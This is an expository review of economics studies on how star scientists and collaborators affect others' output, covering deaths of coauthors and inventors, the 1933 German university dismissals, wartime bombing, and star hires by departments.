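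#### How this fits the keyword result

The two studies agree well on quality. Adding the coefficients for Si and Wang's middle and close groups gives a total loss of 1 − exp(0.030 − 0.202) = 15.8% in impact-weighted papers, compared with 16.6% in the other study for the quarter of coauthors who shared the most keywords with the star. The match is partly luck, because the groups differ and Si and Wang had no comparison group of coauthors who had not lost a star.

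When Si and Wang replaced their index with three measures based on the papers each scientist cites, distant coauthors still published less, but the extra loss for close coauthors mostly disappeared. They calculate that the alternative measures put enough pairs in the wrong group to explain this. Their explanation is plausible, but the result for close coauthors still depends on how one measures closeness.

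The losses of distant coauthors also suggest that some people's work suffers without a partner's skills, an explanation for which the earlier study found little support. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the earlier study tested the effect of keyword overlap only on quality-weighted output, and the new data show no clear loss for distant coauthors on that measure either.

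Si and Wang estimate that distant coauthors at the star's own institution lost 28 to 37% more output than middle-distance coauthors there, depending on the measure. Close coauthors at the same institution had no significant extra loss. Si and Wang suggest that close colleagues take over laboratory space and funds they had competed with the star for, whereas distant coauthors have difficulty replacing a specialist from another field on the same campus. This could also explain why the earlier study found no overall effect of location. But the percentages are rough because the distant group at the same institution contains only about 190 pairs.

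### The working partnership

A collaborator may also be hard to replace because two people have learned to work together. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, use "team-specific capital" to mean skills and knowledge that are useful only within a particular working relationship. To measure its value, they linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. These were mostly ordinary inventors, who had applied for 2.5 patents on average, compared with 2.3 for all inventors.

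For each inventor who died, the team chose a living one with the same year of birth and the same number of patent applications. They compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of the inventors who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the matched living inventors. The records do not give causes of death, but the results held when the team left out inventors who had ever claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses.

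Eight years after the death, the survivors' total earnings were 4% lower than expected, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent count, weighted by later citations, was 15% lower. The losses showed no sign of fading. They grew gradually, partly because an invention takes time to become a patent and earlier joint work keeps paying for a while.

#### Separating the partnership from general talent

An inventor's death seems to hurt co-inventors rather than colleagues in general. Jaravel and colleagues found no fall in earnings or patents among 13,828 inventors who had shared an employer, but not a patent, with the person who died. These colleagues' patenting even rose slightly, perhaps because the death opened up promotions or resources. People who had only a co-inventor in common with the deceased were also unaffected.

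The loss might still come from a few brilliant inventors who raised the output of weaker partners. To test this, the team divided both the deceased and the survivors into quarters by their earnings three years before the death. The table shows the average yearly change in the survivor's total earnings, and † marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Earnings of the inventor who died | Survivor in lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
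|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −$2,652 | −$1,301 | +$1,298 | +$902 |
| Second quarter | −$3,573 | −$2,798† | −$810 | −$1,308 |
| Third quarter | −$5,656† | −$4,151† | −$3,243† | −$2,939 |
| Highest quarter | −$6,566 | −$5,132† | −$4,853 | −$7,037† |

People lost more income after the death of a higher-earning collaborator, but they also lost income after the death of one at their own level, a loss that learning from a superior cannot explain.

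In the last column, survivors in the highest quarter of earnings had no significant loss after a lower-earning co-inventor died. If that co-inventor was in the lowest quarter, the margin of error rules out an average loss above roughly $1,200 a year, but if they were in the third quarter, it allows a loss of up to about $8,000. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to support a more accomplished person. However, earnings are an imperfect measure of output, and these lower earners were fellow inventors rather than support staff.

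Survivors also lost more when they had done more of their work with the person who died. The average survivor had made 55% of their patents with that person, and each 10 percentage points above that average added about $750 to the survivor's yearly loss. Losses were larger after longer and more recent collaborations too. In *Superstar Extinction*, by contrast, frequent and recent coauthors did not lose significantly more than others. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that a star's ideas may reach people who rarely work with the star, whereas an ordinary partnership is valuable because the partners work together.

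Patent counts give the clearest evidence. In the years after the death, survivors' patents fell by about 9%, while their patents made without the deceased fell by about 3%. Most of the loss was therefore joint inventions that no longer happened. Some of that loss is unavoidable when a partner dies, but survivors who could easily find an equally good partner would have made up for it within a few years.

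#### Why shared experience matters for people who are not stars

Longer collaborations might be more valuable because people improve with practice, or because only well-matched pairs stay together. Jaravel and colleagues rejected models in which the value comes from a good fit that stays constant. They conclude that most of the value builds up over successive joint projects.

*Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* found a similar result for two heart procedures, using records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. It compared patients by how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience, a fairly typical difference between teams, reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14%.

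Bankruptcies also break up teams. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive, although the best teams may be the most likely to stay together.

A person of average ability can therefore be hard to replace, because a successor starts without the shared history. Shared history matters more when someone is deciding whether to leave a job than whether to take one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any competent assistant adds 2% to a researcher's output in the first year and 10% by the fifth. If an assistant leaves after five years and a newcomer takes over, the researcher's output falls by about 8 percentage points the next year. But if two equally good candidates would both stay for ten years, it makes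 no difference which of them takes the job. A candidate can count shared experience as part of their marginal contribution only if they would stay longer than whoever would otherwise be hired, or would learn to work with the researcher faster or better.

### Reputation

A tie to a star can also change how other scientists treat a coauthor's work, even if the work stays the same. Betancourt, Jochem and Otner (2023), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, call a collaboration a "pipe" when it carries knowledge to the coauthor and a "prism" when it changes how outsiders see the coauthor. To isolate the prism effect, they looked at papers that already existed when a star won the Nobel Prize in Physics. They compared papers by winners' coauthors with papers by coauthors of nominees who never won.

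After the prize, citations to papers by the winners' coauthors rose by 59% relative to the comparison papers. Some of these papers were published after the pair began collaborating, so the winner's ideas might have improved them. Betancourt and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the papers that a coauthor had published before first working with the winner, which the collaboration could not have improved. Citations to these still rose by 29%.

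The gain coincided with the award, and its size depended on how visible the tie was and how uncertain the coauthor's quality was. Betancourt and colleagues had expected the largest gain for repeat coauthors who were not stars themselves, since readers would notice the connection and know less about the coauthor's quality. But a prize may also draw attention to the winner's whole topic. Frequent coauthors probably work on closer topics, so this could also explain a larger gain for them.

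The 29% gain shows how much citations can depend on reputation, and this dependence may explain some of the citations that coauthors lose after a star dies. Reputation can also affect measures based on journals. Betancourt and colleagues retell a story in which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when it arrived without his name, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

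Fame is unlikely to explain all of the losses coauthors suffer after a scientist dies. If it did, Oettl argues, coauthors of lone wolves should have suffered and coauthors of mavens should not have. Oettl adds that a past tie to an eminent scientist still signals quality after the scientist dies. That argument is weaker for new papers, because a living star could have recommended them.

Extra attention can still help science when it goes to good work that others have overlooked. Betancourt and colleagues also studied "sleeping beauties", papers that go almost unnoticed for years before they become highly cited. Such papers by winners' coauthors gained readers sooner than those by nominees' coauthors.

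## The dismissals from German universities in the 1930s

The best evidence on how star scientists affect department colleagues who never wrote a paper with them comes from Nazi Germany, where the government removed about 15% of university researchers within two years. Studies of sudden deaths mostly follow a star's coauthors, so they provide little evidence about these other colleagues.

### The law of 7 April 1933

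Just over two months after taking power, the National Socialist government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most professors were civil servants, and further decrees extended the law to other university staff. The government used it to force out people of "non-Aryan" descent, which in practice meant anyone with a Jewish grandparent, and people it considered politically unreliable, including all members of the Communist Party. The law at first exempted those who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Some exempt scientists resigned anyway, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber. The citizenship laws of 1935 ended the exemption.

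Waldinger counted the losses in three fields, including everyone with the right to lecture at a German university, from junior lecturers to full professors.

| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start of 1933 | 287 | 466 | 224 |
| Dismissed in 1933 or 1934 | 39 (13.6%) | 61 (13.1%) | 41 (18.3%) |
| Their share of top-journal papers, 1925–1932 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
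| Their share of citations to those papers | 39.4% | 19.0% | 46.8% |

The physicists and mathematicians who lost their posts, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and John von Neumann, were much more influential than those who stayed. The difference was smaller in chemistry.

Nearly all of the dismissed scientists emigrated at once, most eventually to the United States. Of the few who remained in Germany, most died in concentration camps or by suicide. Joint work with former colleagues at German universities practically stopped.

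The losses varied widely, even within one university. Göttingen, one of the leading universities of the time, lost 9 of its 21 physicists (43%) and 10 of its 17 mathematicians (59%), but none of its 17 chemists. Of the 33 physics departments in the country, 17 lost nobody.

### Why the uneven losses allow a comparison

If the output of German mathematicians fell after 1933, the cause might be lost colleagues, but it might also be political interference or the decline of German journals. Mathematicians who stayed at Göttingen and Erlangen worked under the same regime and published in the same journals, but those at Göttingen lost more than half of their colleagues, while those at Erlangen lost none. A difference-in-differences comparison between such departments removes the effect of anything that influenced them all equally.

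Who was dismissed, and when, also had little to do with how the remaining scientists' research was going. People often did not know that a colleague had a Jewish grandparent. The affected departments were larger and better than average, but this does not bias the comparison if affected and unaffected departments would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

Waldinger reconstructed the membership of every physics, chemistry and mathematics department from the university calendars of 1925 to 1938. His main source for the dismissals was a list of about 1,650 displaced scholars, which émigrés had published in 1936 to help the scholars find work abroad. He measured output as the number of papers a researcher published each year in the leading journals, or as the number of citations those papers received over the next 50 years. For example, two papers from 1932 with 5 and 7 later citations give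 a citation-weighted output of 12 for that year.

Waldinger's physics data exclude *Zeitschrift für Physik*, then one of the most important journals in the field, because the citation database did not cover it after 1927. The journal published about 700 papers in 1930 alone. Leaving it out need not bias the comparison between departments, but it makes the measure of a physicist's output much cruder.

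### Separating the quality of colleagues from their number

A department that loses people becomes smaller, and it may also become weaker. Either change could matter. Good colleagues give better advice, while a larger department makes it easier to find someone who works on a related problem and may leave each person with less teaching. The basic equation therefore includes both:

papersᵢₜ = β₁ + β₂ × Qualityₜ₋₁ + β₃ × Numberₜ₋₁ + age + year + researcher + error

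Here papersᵢₜ is the output of researcher *i* in year *t*. Quality is the average yearly output of the researcher's departmental colleagues, and Number is the number of those colleagues. Both are from the previous year, since advice takes time to affect publications. The next three terms adjust for the researcher's age bracket, the calendar year and everything about the researcher that stays the same over time.

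Estimating this equation directly would bring back the problem of sorting, because improving departments attract better people. Waldinger instead used the dismissals as instruments. An instrument is a source of variation that changes a researcher's colleagues without affecting the researcher's output in any other way. Two quantities need two instruments:

- The first is the number of people the department lost.
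- The second is the fall in average quality that the dismissals caused. It equals the department's average before 1933 minus the average of those who kept their posts, or zero if the average rose.

Suppose a department has four researchers with yearly outputs of 30, 10, 10 and 10, an average of 15. If the government dismisses the first, the average falls to 10, so the department has lost one researcher and 5 points of quality. If it dismisses one of the others, the department has still lost one researcher, but the average rises to 16.7 and the fall in quality counts as 0. Comparing departments with these two kinds of loss separates the effect of losing a strong colleague from the effect of losing any colleague.

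The model first predicts each department's quality and size from the dismissals, then relates researchers' output to those predictions, so ordinary hiring and departures cannot drive the result. Researchers who later moved kept the values for the department where they worked at the start of 1933, because they might have moved in response to the dismissals.

### Colleagues in the same department

Waldinger published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2012. According to its abstract, even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers. The table shows the main published estimates for the number of papers, from a review by Onozuka (小野塚, 2012), *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*. The average outputs come from Waldinger's 2009 working paper, and the upper limits follow from the published standard errors.

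| Papers per researcher per year | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Effect of one more unit of colleagues' quality | −0.054 | −0.010 | −0.022 |
| Upper end of the 95% range | +0.015 | +0.019 | +0.029 |
| Effect of one more colleague | +0.035 | +0.019 | +0.032 |
| Upper end of the 95% range | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

None of the effects is statistically significant, and the effects of colleague quality have the opposite sign from what we would expect if colleagues helped. A one-unit increase in quality means that the average colleague's papers from a given year eventually receive one more citation.

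To make the unit more concrete, Waldinger considered a physics department of average size and quality that loses a typical Nobel laureate. The department has 13.2 members with an average quality of 5.06, and the laureate's quality is 17.22. The average for those who remain is

(13.2 × 5.06 − 17.22) / 12.2 = 4.06

which is a fall of 1.00. The working paper estimated the effect of such a fall directly from the dismissals. With 95% confidence, it ruled out a loss of more than 0.0017 papers a year for each remaining physicist, or about 0.3% of average output. For chemists the limit was 0.05 papers, or 3%. For mathematicians, who have no Nobel Prize, Waldinger considered the loss of one of the top 20 researchers in the field, and the limit was 0.054 papers, or 16%.

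The physics limit looks extraordinarily tight mainly because the central estimate is a gain of 0.03 papers, or 6%, which nobody would expect from losing a laureate. It also leaves out the effect of the department shrinking by one person, which is estimated at a loss of 0.025 papers, with a 95% range that extends to a loss of about 0.06, or 12% of average output. The evidence against an effect of colleagues' quality is therefore much stronger than the evidence against an effect of department size, and both are weakest in mathematics.

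One result in the working paper does point to a loss. When Waldinger estimated the effects in percentages, with the same kind of Poisson model as in *Superstar Extinction*, each dismissed mathematician was associated with about 16% fewer papers by each one who stayed. This was significant at the 5% level, but citation-weighted output did not fall significantly. Waldinger estimated the effects of both the quality and the number of colleagues, in three fields and on two measures of output, so one such result could easily be chance.

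Waldinger also found no effect when he looked separately at scientists under and over 50, left out the turbulent years 1933 and 1934, or counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as the other theoretical physicists in the department. The specialisms had only 3.5 members on average, so the main result is unlikely to come from counting irrelevant colleagues. In physics and chemistry, the quality of the best third of colleagues made no measurable difference either.

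### Other changes in the affected departments

The dismissals affected the scientists who stayed in ways other than the loss of colleagues. Disruption and extra teaching would have lowered their output, making any peer effect look larger than it was. Since Waldinger found no effect, the more serious worry is that those who stayed also benefited from the dismissals in some way, and that this benefit hid a real loss from having fewer peers.

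#### Vacant chairs

Ambitious researchers might have worked harder, hoping to get a dismissed professor's post. Many chairs stayed empty for years because the German states didn't want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension. The physicist Max Wien complained in late 1934 that 17 of Germany's 100 physics chairs were vacant, when two or three would have been normal. Waldinger found that losing colleagues did not measurably change a researcher's chance of promotion. This makes a strong change in incentives less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people may compete harder for a post even if their chances stay the same.

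#### Funding and political favour

Waldinger found no sign that the government compensated damaged departments with money. Salaries depended on rank and hardly changed, but researchers could also apply for project grants from a national funding body. Waldinger compared the grant recipients in 1928/29 with those in 1937/38 and found that physicists who had lost strong colleagues were less likely to have a grant afterwards. The records list only the recipients, not the amounts.

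Having enthusiastic Nazis on the staff might also have helped a department, but Waldinger found that they were no more common in departments with dismissals. He identified them by whether they were among the 839 professors who signed a public declaration of support for Hitler in November 1933, rather than by party membership, because most university researchers eventually joined the party.

#### Inherited laboratories

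A chemist who took over a dismissed colleague's laboratory could have become more productive even while missing the colleague's advice. Mathematicians had no laboratories to inherit, and they showed no clear effect of their colleagues' quality either. Theoretical physicists also showed no clear effect, but there were only 50 of them and the estimates for them are very imprecise.

#### Earlier trends

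If the affected departments had already been improving faster than the others, continued improvement could have masked a loss. Waldinger checked for this by pretending that the dismissals had happened in 1930 and using only data from before the real ones. The false dismissals had no significant effect. His main conclusion also held when he allowed each university its own steady trend.

The checks make a large hidden benefit unlikely. A bigger limitation is that the data end in 1938, at most five years after the dismissals. In *Superstar Extinction*, coauthors' losses took three to four years to become statistically significant and then kept growing. According to Onozuka, the published article mentions the lack of long-run effects as a possible reason for finding nothing.

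A comparison between departments also misses any loss that scientists across the country shared. German researchers wrote to each other constantly and travelled to conferences, and when Niels Bohr gave two weeks of lectures in Göttingen in 1922, physicists came from all over Germany and beyond. If losing Max Born's ideas hurt a theorist in Munich as much as one in Göttingen, the comparison would show no effect. Waldinger found that scientists who had worked in the same department as the dismissed scientists did no worse than others, but he stresses that this does not mean the dismissals left German science unharmed.

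### Coauthors

The 2009 working paper also examined physicists and chemists who lost a coauthor through the dismissals. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced an average researcher's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians rarely coauthored papers, and only one who stayed in Germany had lost a coauthor, so the paper gives no estimate for them.

Waldinger compared scientists who had published with a dismissed colleague between 1928 and 1932 to scientists who had not. The number of coauthors lost made no clear difference, but output fell more when the lost coauthor had been more productive. Waldinger takes this as evidence that grief was not the main cause, since people would presumably grieve for less productive coauthors too.

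The effect came from recent collaborations. Waldinger found no significant loss among scientists whose last joint paper was more than about four years old. The contrast between recent and former coauthors is clear in chemistry, but in physics the estimate for former coauthors is so imprecise that they could have lost just as much as recent ones. The importance of recent work fits the later finding that ordinary inventors lose most when a frequent and current partner dies, but differs from *Superstar Extinction*, where the average collaboration had ended nine years before the death.

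As in the studies of deaths, Waldinger repeated the analysis without papers written with the lost coauthor. Output still fell significantly, which suggests a spillover. However, citation-weighted output in chemistry fell more with these papers excluded than with all papers counted. That could only be true if joint papers with the dismissed coauthor had increased after the dismissal, so the draft may contain an error. The estimates for the plain number of papers do not have this problem.

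There are other reasons for caution. Chemists who lost a coauthor seem to have already been publishing slightly less just before 1933, which raises doubts about parallel trends. In both fields, the output of scientists who lost a coauthor recovered towards the end of the period, whereas the output of coauthors of stars who died did not. Waldinger considered the results very similar to the early life-science estimates, but the German figures are clearly higher than the final life-science range of 5 to 8%.

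#### What the published article kept

Discussions of the study often cite the coauthor figures of 13% and 16.5%, but these come from the 2009 working paper. The abstract of the 2012 article reports only the local result. Onozuka's review, which covers the article's equation and main estimates, describes a study of departmental colleagues and cites Azoulay and colleagues for evidence on coauthors. The coauthor figures are therefore best treated as preliminary results, not as findings of the journal article.

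#### How both results can be true

Colleagues in the same department rarely wrote papers together. In the working paper's data, about 33% of physics papers had more than one author. About 11% had a coauthor on the faculty of a German university, and only about 4% had one from the same university. The share with a coauthor from the same university was 5% in chemistry and 3% in mathematics.

The departmental comparison therefore mostly covers scientists who shared a department with dismissed colleagues but had not collaborated with them, so it could miss even a substantial effect of losing a coauthor. If, to use invented numbers, one in ten of the physicists who stayed in a department had recently written with a dismissed colleague, and each of them lost 13% of their output, the department's average would fall by only 1.3%, which the study could not have detected.

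Onozuka concludes that the strength of a tie matters more than geographical distance. This reading is reasonable and agrees with the studies of deaths. In those studies, coauthors at the star's institution lost no more than coauthors elsewhere, and an inventor's colleagues who had not shared a patent with the inventor lost nothing. But scientists choose their coauthors, often because they have something particular to offer each other, so the result does not show that two colleagues would gain as much if a manager assigned them to work together.

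The coauthor estimate also leaves out many of the people who did most of the daily work. In chemistry, 76% of papers had several authors, but only 12% had a coauthor on the faculty of a German university. A large share of the other coauthors were assistants and doctoral students, who are not in the data.

### Doctoral students

For doctoral students, the quality of the local department mattered a great deal. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the same dismissals to study people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. The best students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to work with a leading mathematician, so the success of graduates from those universities does not show how much they learned there. The dismissals abruptly lowered the quality of some departments and left others unchanged, for reasons unrelated to the students'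 talent.

The measure of quality was the average number of citations per faculty member. A rise of one standard deviation had these effects on a student's prospects:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Publishing the dissertation in a top journal | +13 percentage points |
| Becoming a full professor | +10 percentage points |
| Having at least one citation over a lifetime | +16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | +6.3 |

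A gain of 6.3 citations is more than half the average student's lifetime total of about 11. Students also became more likely to be cited at all, so the gain did not come only from a few exceptional careers. Studying the 1920s and 1930s also makes it possible to follow every career to its end. Some lasted into the 1980s, long after any immediate disruption from the dismissals had passed.

Better mathematicians may have helped students by suggesting more promising problems, correcting mistakes or recommending them for posts. Recommendations and contacts may explain much of the effect on becoming a professor. It is harder to explain the effects on the dissertation and citations this way, although well-known supervisors can help there too. Nearly all dismissed professors left the country, so they had little chance to keep supervising informally. Losing a supervisor also interrupted the work of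 students partway through a doctorate, which is a different harm from being taught by weaker mathematicians throughout.

#### Why students might gain where professors do not

In another version of the study, Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university. A student in 1930 depended on the local faculty for research problems, criticism and introductions, while an established professor could also get these by letter or at a conference.

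The life-science results support this, since coauthors early in their careers lost the most when a star died. The star's former trainees did not suffer especially badly, but they had already finished their training and could keep using what they had learned. A study of losses after a death cannot measure that benefit, whereas *Quality Matters* compares students who received different training.

The contrast between students and professors is uncertain, however, because the student results cover only mathematics, the field in which the estimates for professors are least precise. Mathematics professors could have gained appreciably from better colleagues without the study detecting it. The outcomes also differ. A small improvement in a dissertation might decide whether someone has an academic career, while a similar improvement in an established professor's work might not change the number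 of papers.

*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs 2024) examines advisers and students in economics. Sorting is a problem there too, because promising students seek out successful advisers, who can choose among them. The dismissals help with this problem because they changed the faculty after many students had already made their choice.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

Over a longer period, a department lost far more than the work of the people it dismissed, even if the remaining professors were no less productive. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) followed German and Austrian science departments until 1980 and compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War.

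The bombing provides a second natural experiment because it was inaccurate. The Royal Air Force flew mostly at night, and only about 20% of its bombers got within five miles of their destination. A raid aimed at Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in October 1941 also hit 25 other cities, according to a Progress Forum post that quotes at length Waldinger's article of the same title, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. Whether a particular chemistry building survived therefore depended largely on luck.

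| | Dismissals | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of losing 10% of scientists or buildings | −0.2 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
| Duration | Until at least 1980 | Recovery by 1961 |
| Total loss of top-journal papers up to 1980 | 9,576 (33.5%) | 1,028 (5.7%) |

The recovery date comes from a 2012 version of *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, and the totals come from the passages quoted in the Progress Forum post. By 1970, bombed departments were doing better than expected, possibly because they had replaced old facilities with modern ones.

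Waldinger calculates that the dismissals contributed about nine times as much as the bombing to the decline of German science. That ratio compares the total effects of the two events, which lasted for different lengths of time. For losses of the same proportion, the dismissals had four times the effect of the bombing in the short run.

#### How a department can decline when its members do not

The dismissed scientists went on to publish 1,181 papers in top journals over the same period, about an eighth of what their old departments lost. Since the scientists who stayed were about as productive as before, most of the gap must have come from later appointments. Stars attract other successful scientists, and Waldinger found that the departments that lost stars hired less successful people than they otherwise would have.

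Dismissing a scientist in the top 5% lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, compared with 0.2 for an average scientist. David Hilbert, who had made Göttingen the centre of world mathematics, is said to have replied "There is no mathematics in Göttingen anymore" when a Nazi official asked him in the late 1930s how the subject was faring there without its Jewish mathematicians.

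These figures measure the losses to the departments, not to science as a whole. A gifted physicist who would have joined Göttingen in 1950 probably worked somewhere else, and may have been just as productive there. Princeton gained many of the scientists whom Germany expelled. Crediting a star with all the papers that later recruits write would therefore overstate the star's effect, because most of those recruits would have written papers anyway. Other economists have studied how stars attract recruits by looking at departments that hire a star rather than lose one.

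The weak effect of the bombing may also be particular to its time, when laboratories were cheap by present standards. After a raid severely damaged the University of Cologne's Chemical Institute, the claim came to only about $300,000 in 2011 dollars. Research that depends on rare or specially built equipment may be more vulnerable. A study described by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) found that scientists who lost specialised equipment in explosions, fires and floods at research institutions had a substantial and lasting fall in output.

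## Effects on departments, new recruits and rival scientists

To find out how much a star adds to science as a whole, economists have to study the departments that lose recruits and the scientists who compete with the star's group, as well as the star's own colleagues.

### Private and total gains

A private gain is an increase in the output of one person, department or group. The total gain is the sum of the changes for everyone, including those who lose:

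total gain = gain to the star's circle + change in everyone else's output

Suppose a biologist who publishes five papers a year changes university to work near a star scientist. If the biologist's output stays the same, the new university gains five papers a year and the old one loses five, so science as a whole gains none. If working near the star raises the biologist's output to six, the new university gains six papers a year, but science gains only one.

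When a star scientist dies, coauthors lose a private gain in this sense. Their loss equals the loss to science only if nobody else's output changes.

### Departments that hire a star

In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) studied evolutionary biologists at 140 universities in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. They treated all the evolutionary biologists at a university as one department, including any who officially belonged to another department, such as chemistry. They defined a star as anyone in the top 10% by citation-weighted publications to date. During the period, 106 of the departments recruited a star from elsewhere, and the team used a difference-in-differences model to estimate how output changed after the first star arrived.

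They separated incumbents, who were there before the star, from recruits, who came later. They also separated "related" scientists, who had cited the star's work before the star arrived, from those who had not. Output is the number of papers weighted by citations, and a recruit's quality is the same measure applied to the papers they published before joining.

| Change after a star arrives | All scientists | Related to the star | Unrelated |
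|---|---|---|---|
| Department's output, without the star's own | +46% | +317% | +24% (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Output per incumbent | −6% (not significant) | +96% | −16% (not significant) |
| Average quality of recruits | +64% | +417% | +53% |

The largest percentage changes start from very low levels. Before the star arrived, departments produced 2.02 citation-weighted papers per incumbent each year, and the 9% of incumbents who were related to the star accounted for only 0.12 of that. Nearly doubling 0.12 adds about 0.12 papers per incumbent, whereas a 16% fall in the other 1.90 removes about 0.30. If the loss to unrelated incumbents is real, it more than cancels the gain to related ones. But the 95% range for the effect on unrelated incumbents runs from a 36% loss to a 10% gain, so the evidence that stars harm them is weak.

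The gain to related incumbents is also uncertain, with a 95% range from 8% to about 250%. *Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014), an earlier version with 255 departments, put the gain at 49%. Much of the gain seems to come from writing papers with the star. When the team added the number of these collaborations to the model, the remaining effect on related incumbents shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

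#### How a star could harm unrelated colleagues

Agrawal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a department has a fixed number of posts to fill. A star attracts better applicants in every area, especially the star's own. The department hires the best people it can get, so some posts that would have gone to other areas now go to the star's area. Related incumbents gain more useful colleagues. Unrelated incumbents may get better colleagues too, but fewer in their own area, so they could end up worse off.

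#### Why lower-ranked departments gain more

In the same model, the direct benefit to related incumbents depends on how much the star adds to what the department already has:

percentage gain in output ≈ *e* × *s*

Here *s* is the star's body of work as a percentage of the department's existing work in that area, and *e* is the percentage by which a scientist's output rises when the local body of work grows by 1%. Suppose *e* is 0.1 and the star brings 100 citation-weighted papers. If the department already has 200 in the area, *s* is 50% and the output of related incumbents rises by about 5%. If it has 2,000, *s* is 5% and their output rises by about 0.5%.

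After a star joined a department outside the top 25, the department's output, excluding the star's, rose by about 76% and the quality of its recruits roughly tripled. In top-25 departments, output excluding the star's did not rise, and the quality of recruits rose by about 55%, an increase that was significant only at the 10% level.

Incumbents in the top 25 departments produced 46% less after the star arrived, and it is hard to believe that the star caused this drop. The team ranked departments by their output in the year before the star came. A department that had an unusually good year was more likely to make the top 25 and then return to its usual output, so the ranking may exaggerate the contrast with lower-ranked departments.

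The 2014 version concluded that mid-ranked departments benefited most. The published comparison is only between the top departments and all the others, so it does not show that mid-ranked departments gain more than those at the bottom.

#### Whether the star caused the improvement

Unlike a sudden death, a star's move is a choice. A star may prefer a department that is already improving, or a large donation may pay for both the star and the other recruits. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of improvement before the star arrived. Developmental biology at the same universities did not improve afterwards, as it probably would have if the whole university had become richer. Adjusting for grants from the National Science Foundation made little difference. However, most of these checks would not detect a donation made only to evolutionary biology, and the team describes its results as only suggestive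 of the size of the effects.

Agrawal and colleagues also looked at departments that a star left. Incumbents' output fell by about 21% and the quality of recruits by about 45%. Incumbents therefore seem to lose more when a star leaves than they gain when one arrives. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is because incumbents have by then built up a working relationship with the star, which fits the evidence on long-standing partnerships between inventors.

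#### What the recruits add to science

Recruits account for most of the improvement in a department, but they add much less to science as a whole. The 64% rise in their quality is measured only from papers published before they joined, so it shows that the department attracted better scientists, not that the star improved them. The typical recruit had been publishing at another university for almost ten years, and that university lost them. Agrawal and colleagues think their findings fit a redistribution of existing talent better than an increase in it, though they consider the evidence inconclusive.

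A university can reasonably count better recruits as a benefit of hiring a star, but the study does not measure whether those recruits achieve more there than they would have elsewhere.

### Competitors on the same topics

Scientists also compete for posts, grants and space in journals, so losing a talented peer can be good for a career. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran (2014) studied the output of Soviet mathematicians who stayed after 1992, when many others emigrated. They distinguished between peers who worked on the same topics, worked in the same place, or wrote papers together.

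Borjas and Doran found strong competition between people who worked on the same topics, which implies that those who stayed benefited when such rivals left. They also found evidence of knowledge spillovers when high-quality researchers worked directly with others on new research, so losing such a collaborator hurt.

This need not conflict with *Superstar Extinction*, in which the coauthors closest to the star's topics lost the most, because everyone in that study had written with the star. Someone who works on the same topic can be an unusually useful collaborator or an unusually direct competitor, and which effect is larger may depend on the relationship between the two people. A mixture of the two effects could also help explain why losing colleagues had no clear effect on the average professor in German departments in the 1930s.

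A VoxEU column on peer effects argues that collaboration could increase total output where scientists would otherwise compete for scarce resources. This is plausible because two people working together may solve a problem that neither would have solved alone. By contrast, when a scientist takes a departing rival's post, that scientist's gain may add nothing to total output.

### What happens to a star's field

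The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by examining the fields of 452 elite American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. About half died after a long illness and about two-fifths died suddenly.

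#### Drawing the boundaries of a field

The team needed to define fields without relying on who had worked with or cited the star. They took every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. They then used PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, to find articles related to each one. PubMed's algorithm compares keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, and ignores citations and coauthors. Each paper and its related articles counted as one field.

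The biologist Ira Herskowitz was the last author of 12 papers in the five years before his death in 2003. One of them, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. Fields defined by related articles in this way are very small, and half of all pairs of fields from the same star shared no articles.

The 452 stars had 3,076 fields, each with about 76 articles by the time the star died. For comparison, the team built 31,142 fields in the same way around papers by living stars. Each of these papers had appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two groups of fields developed similarly until the star's death.

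#### Who left and who entered

The table shows the change in the number of articles after the star's death, relative to the comparison fields. It excludes articles by the star.

| Articles in the star's field | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By former collaborators of the star | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the top 1% by citations | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the bottom quarter by citations | −3% (not significant) |
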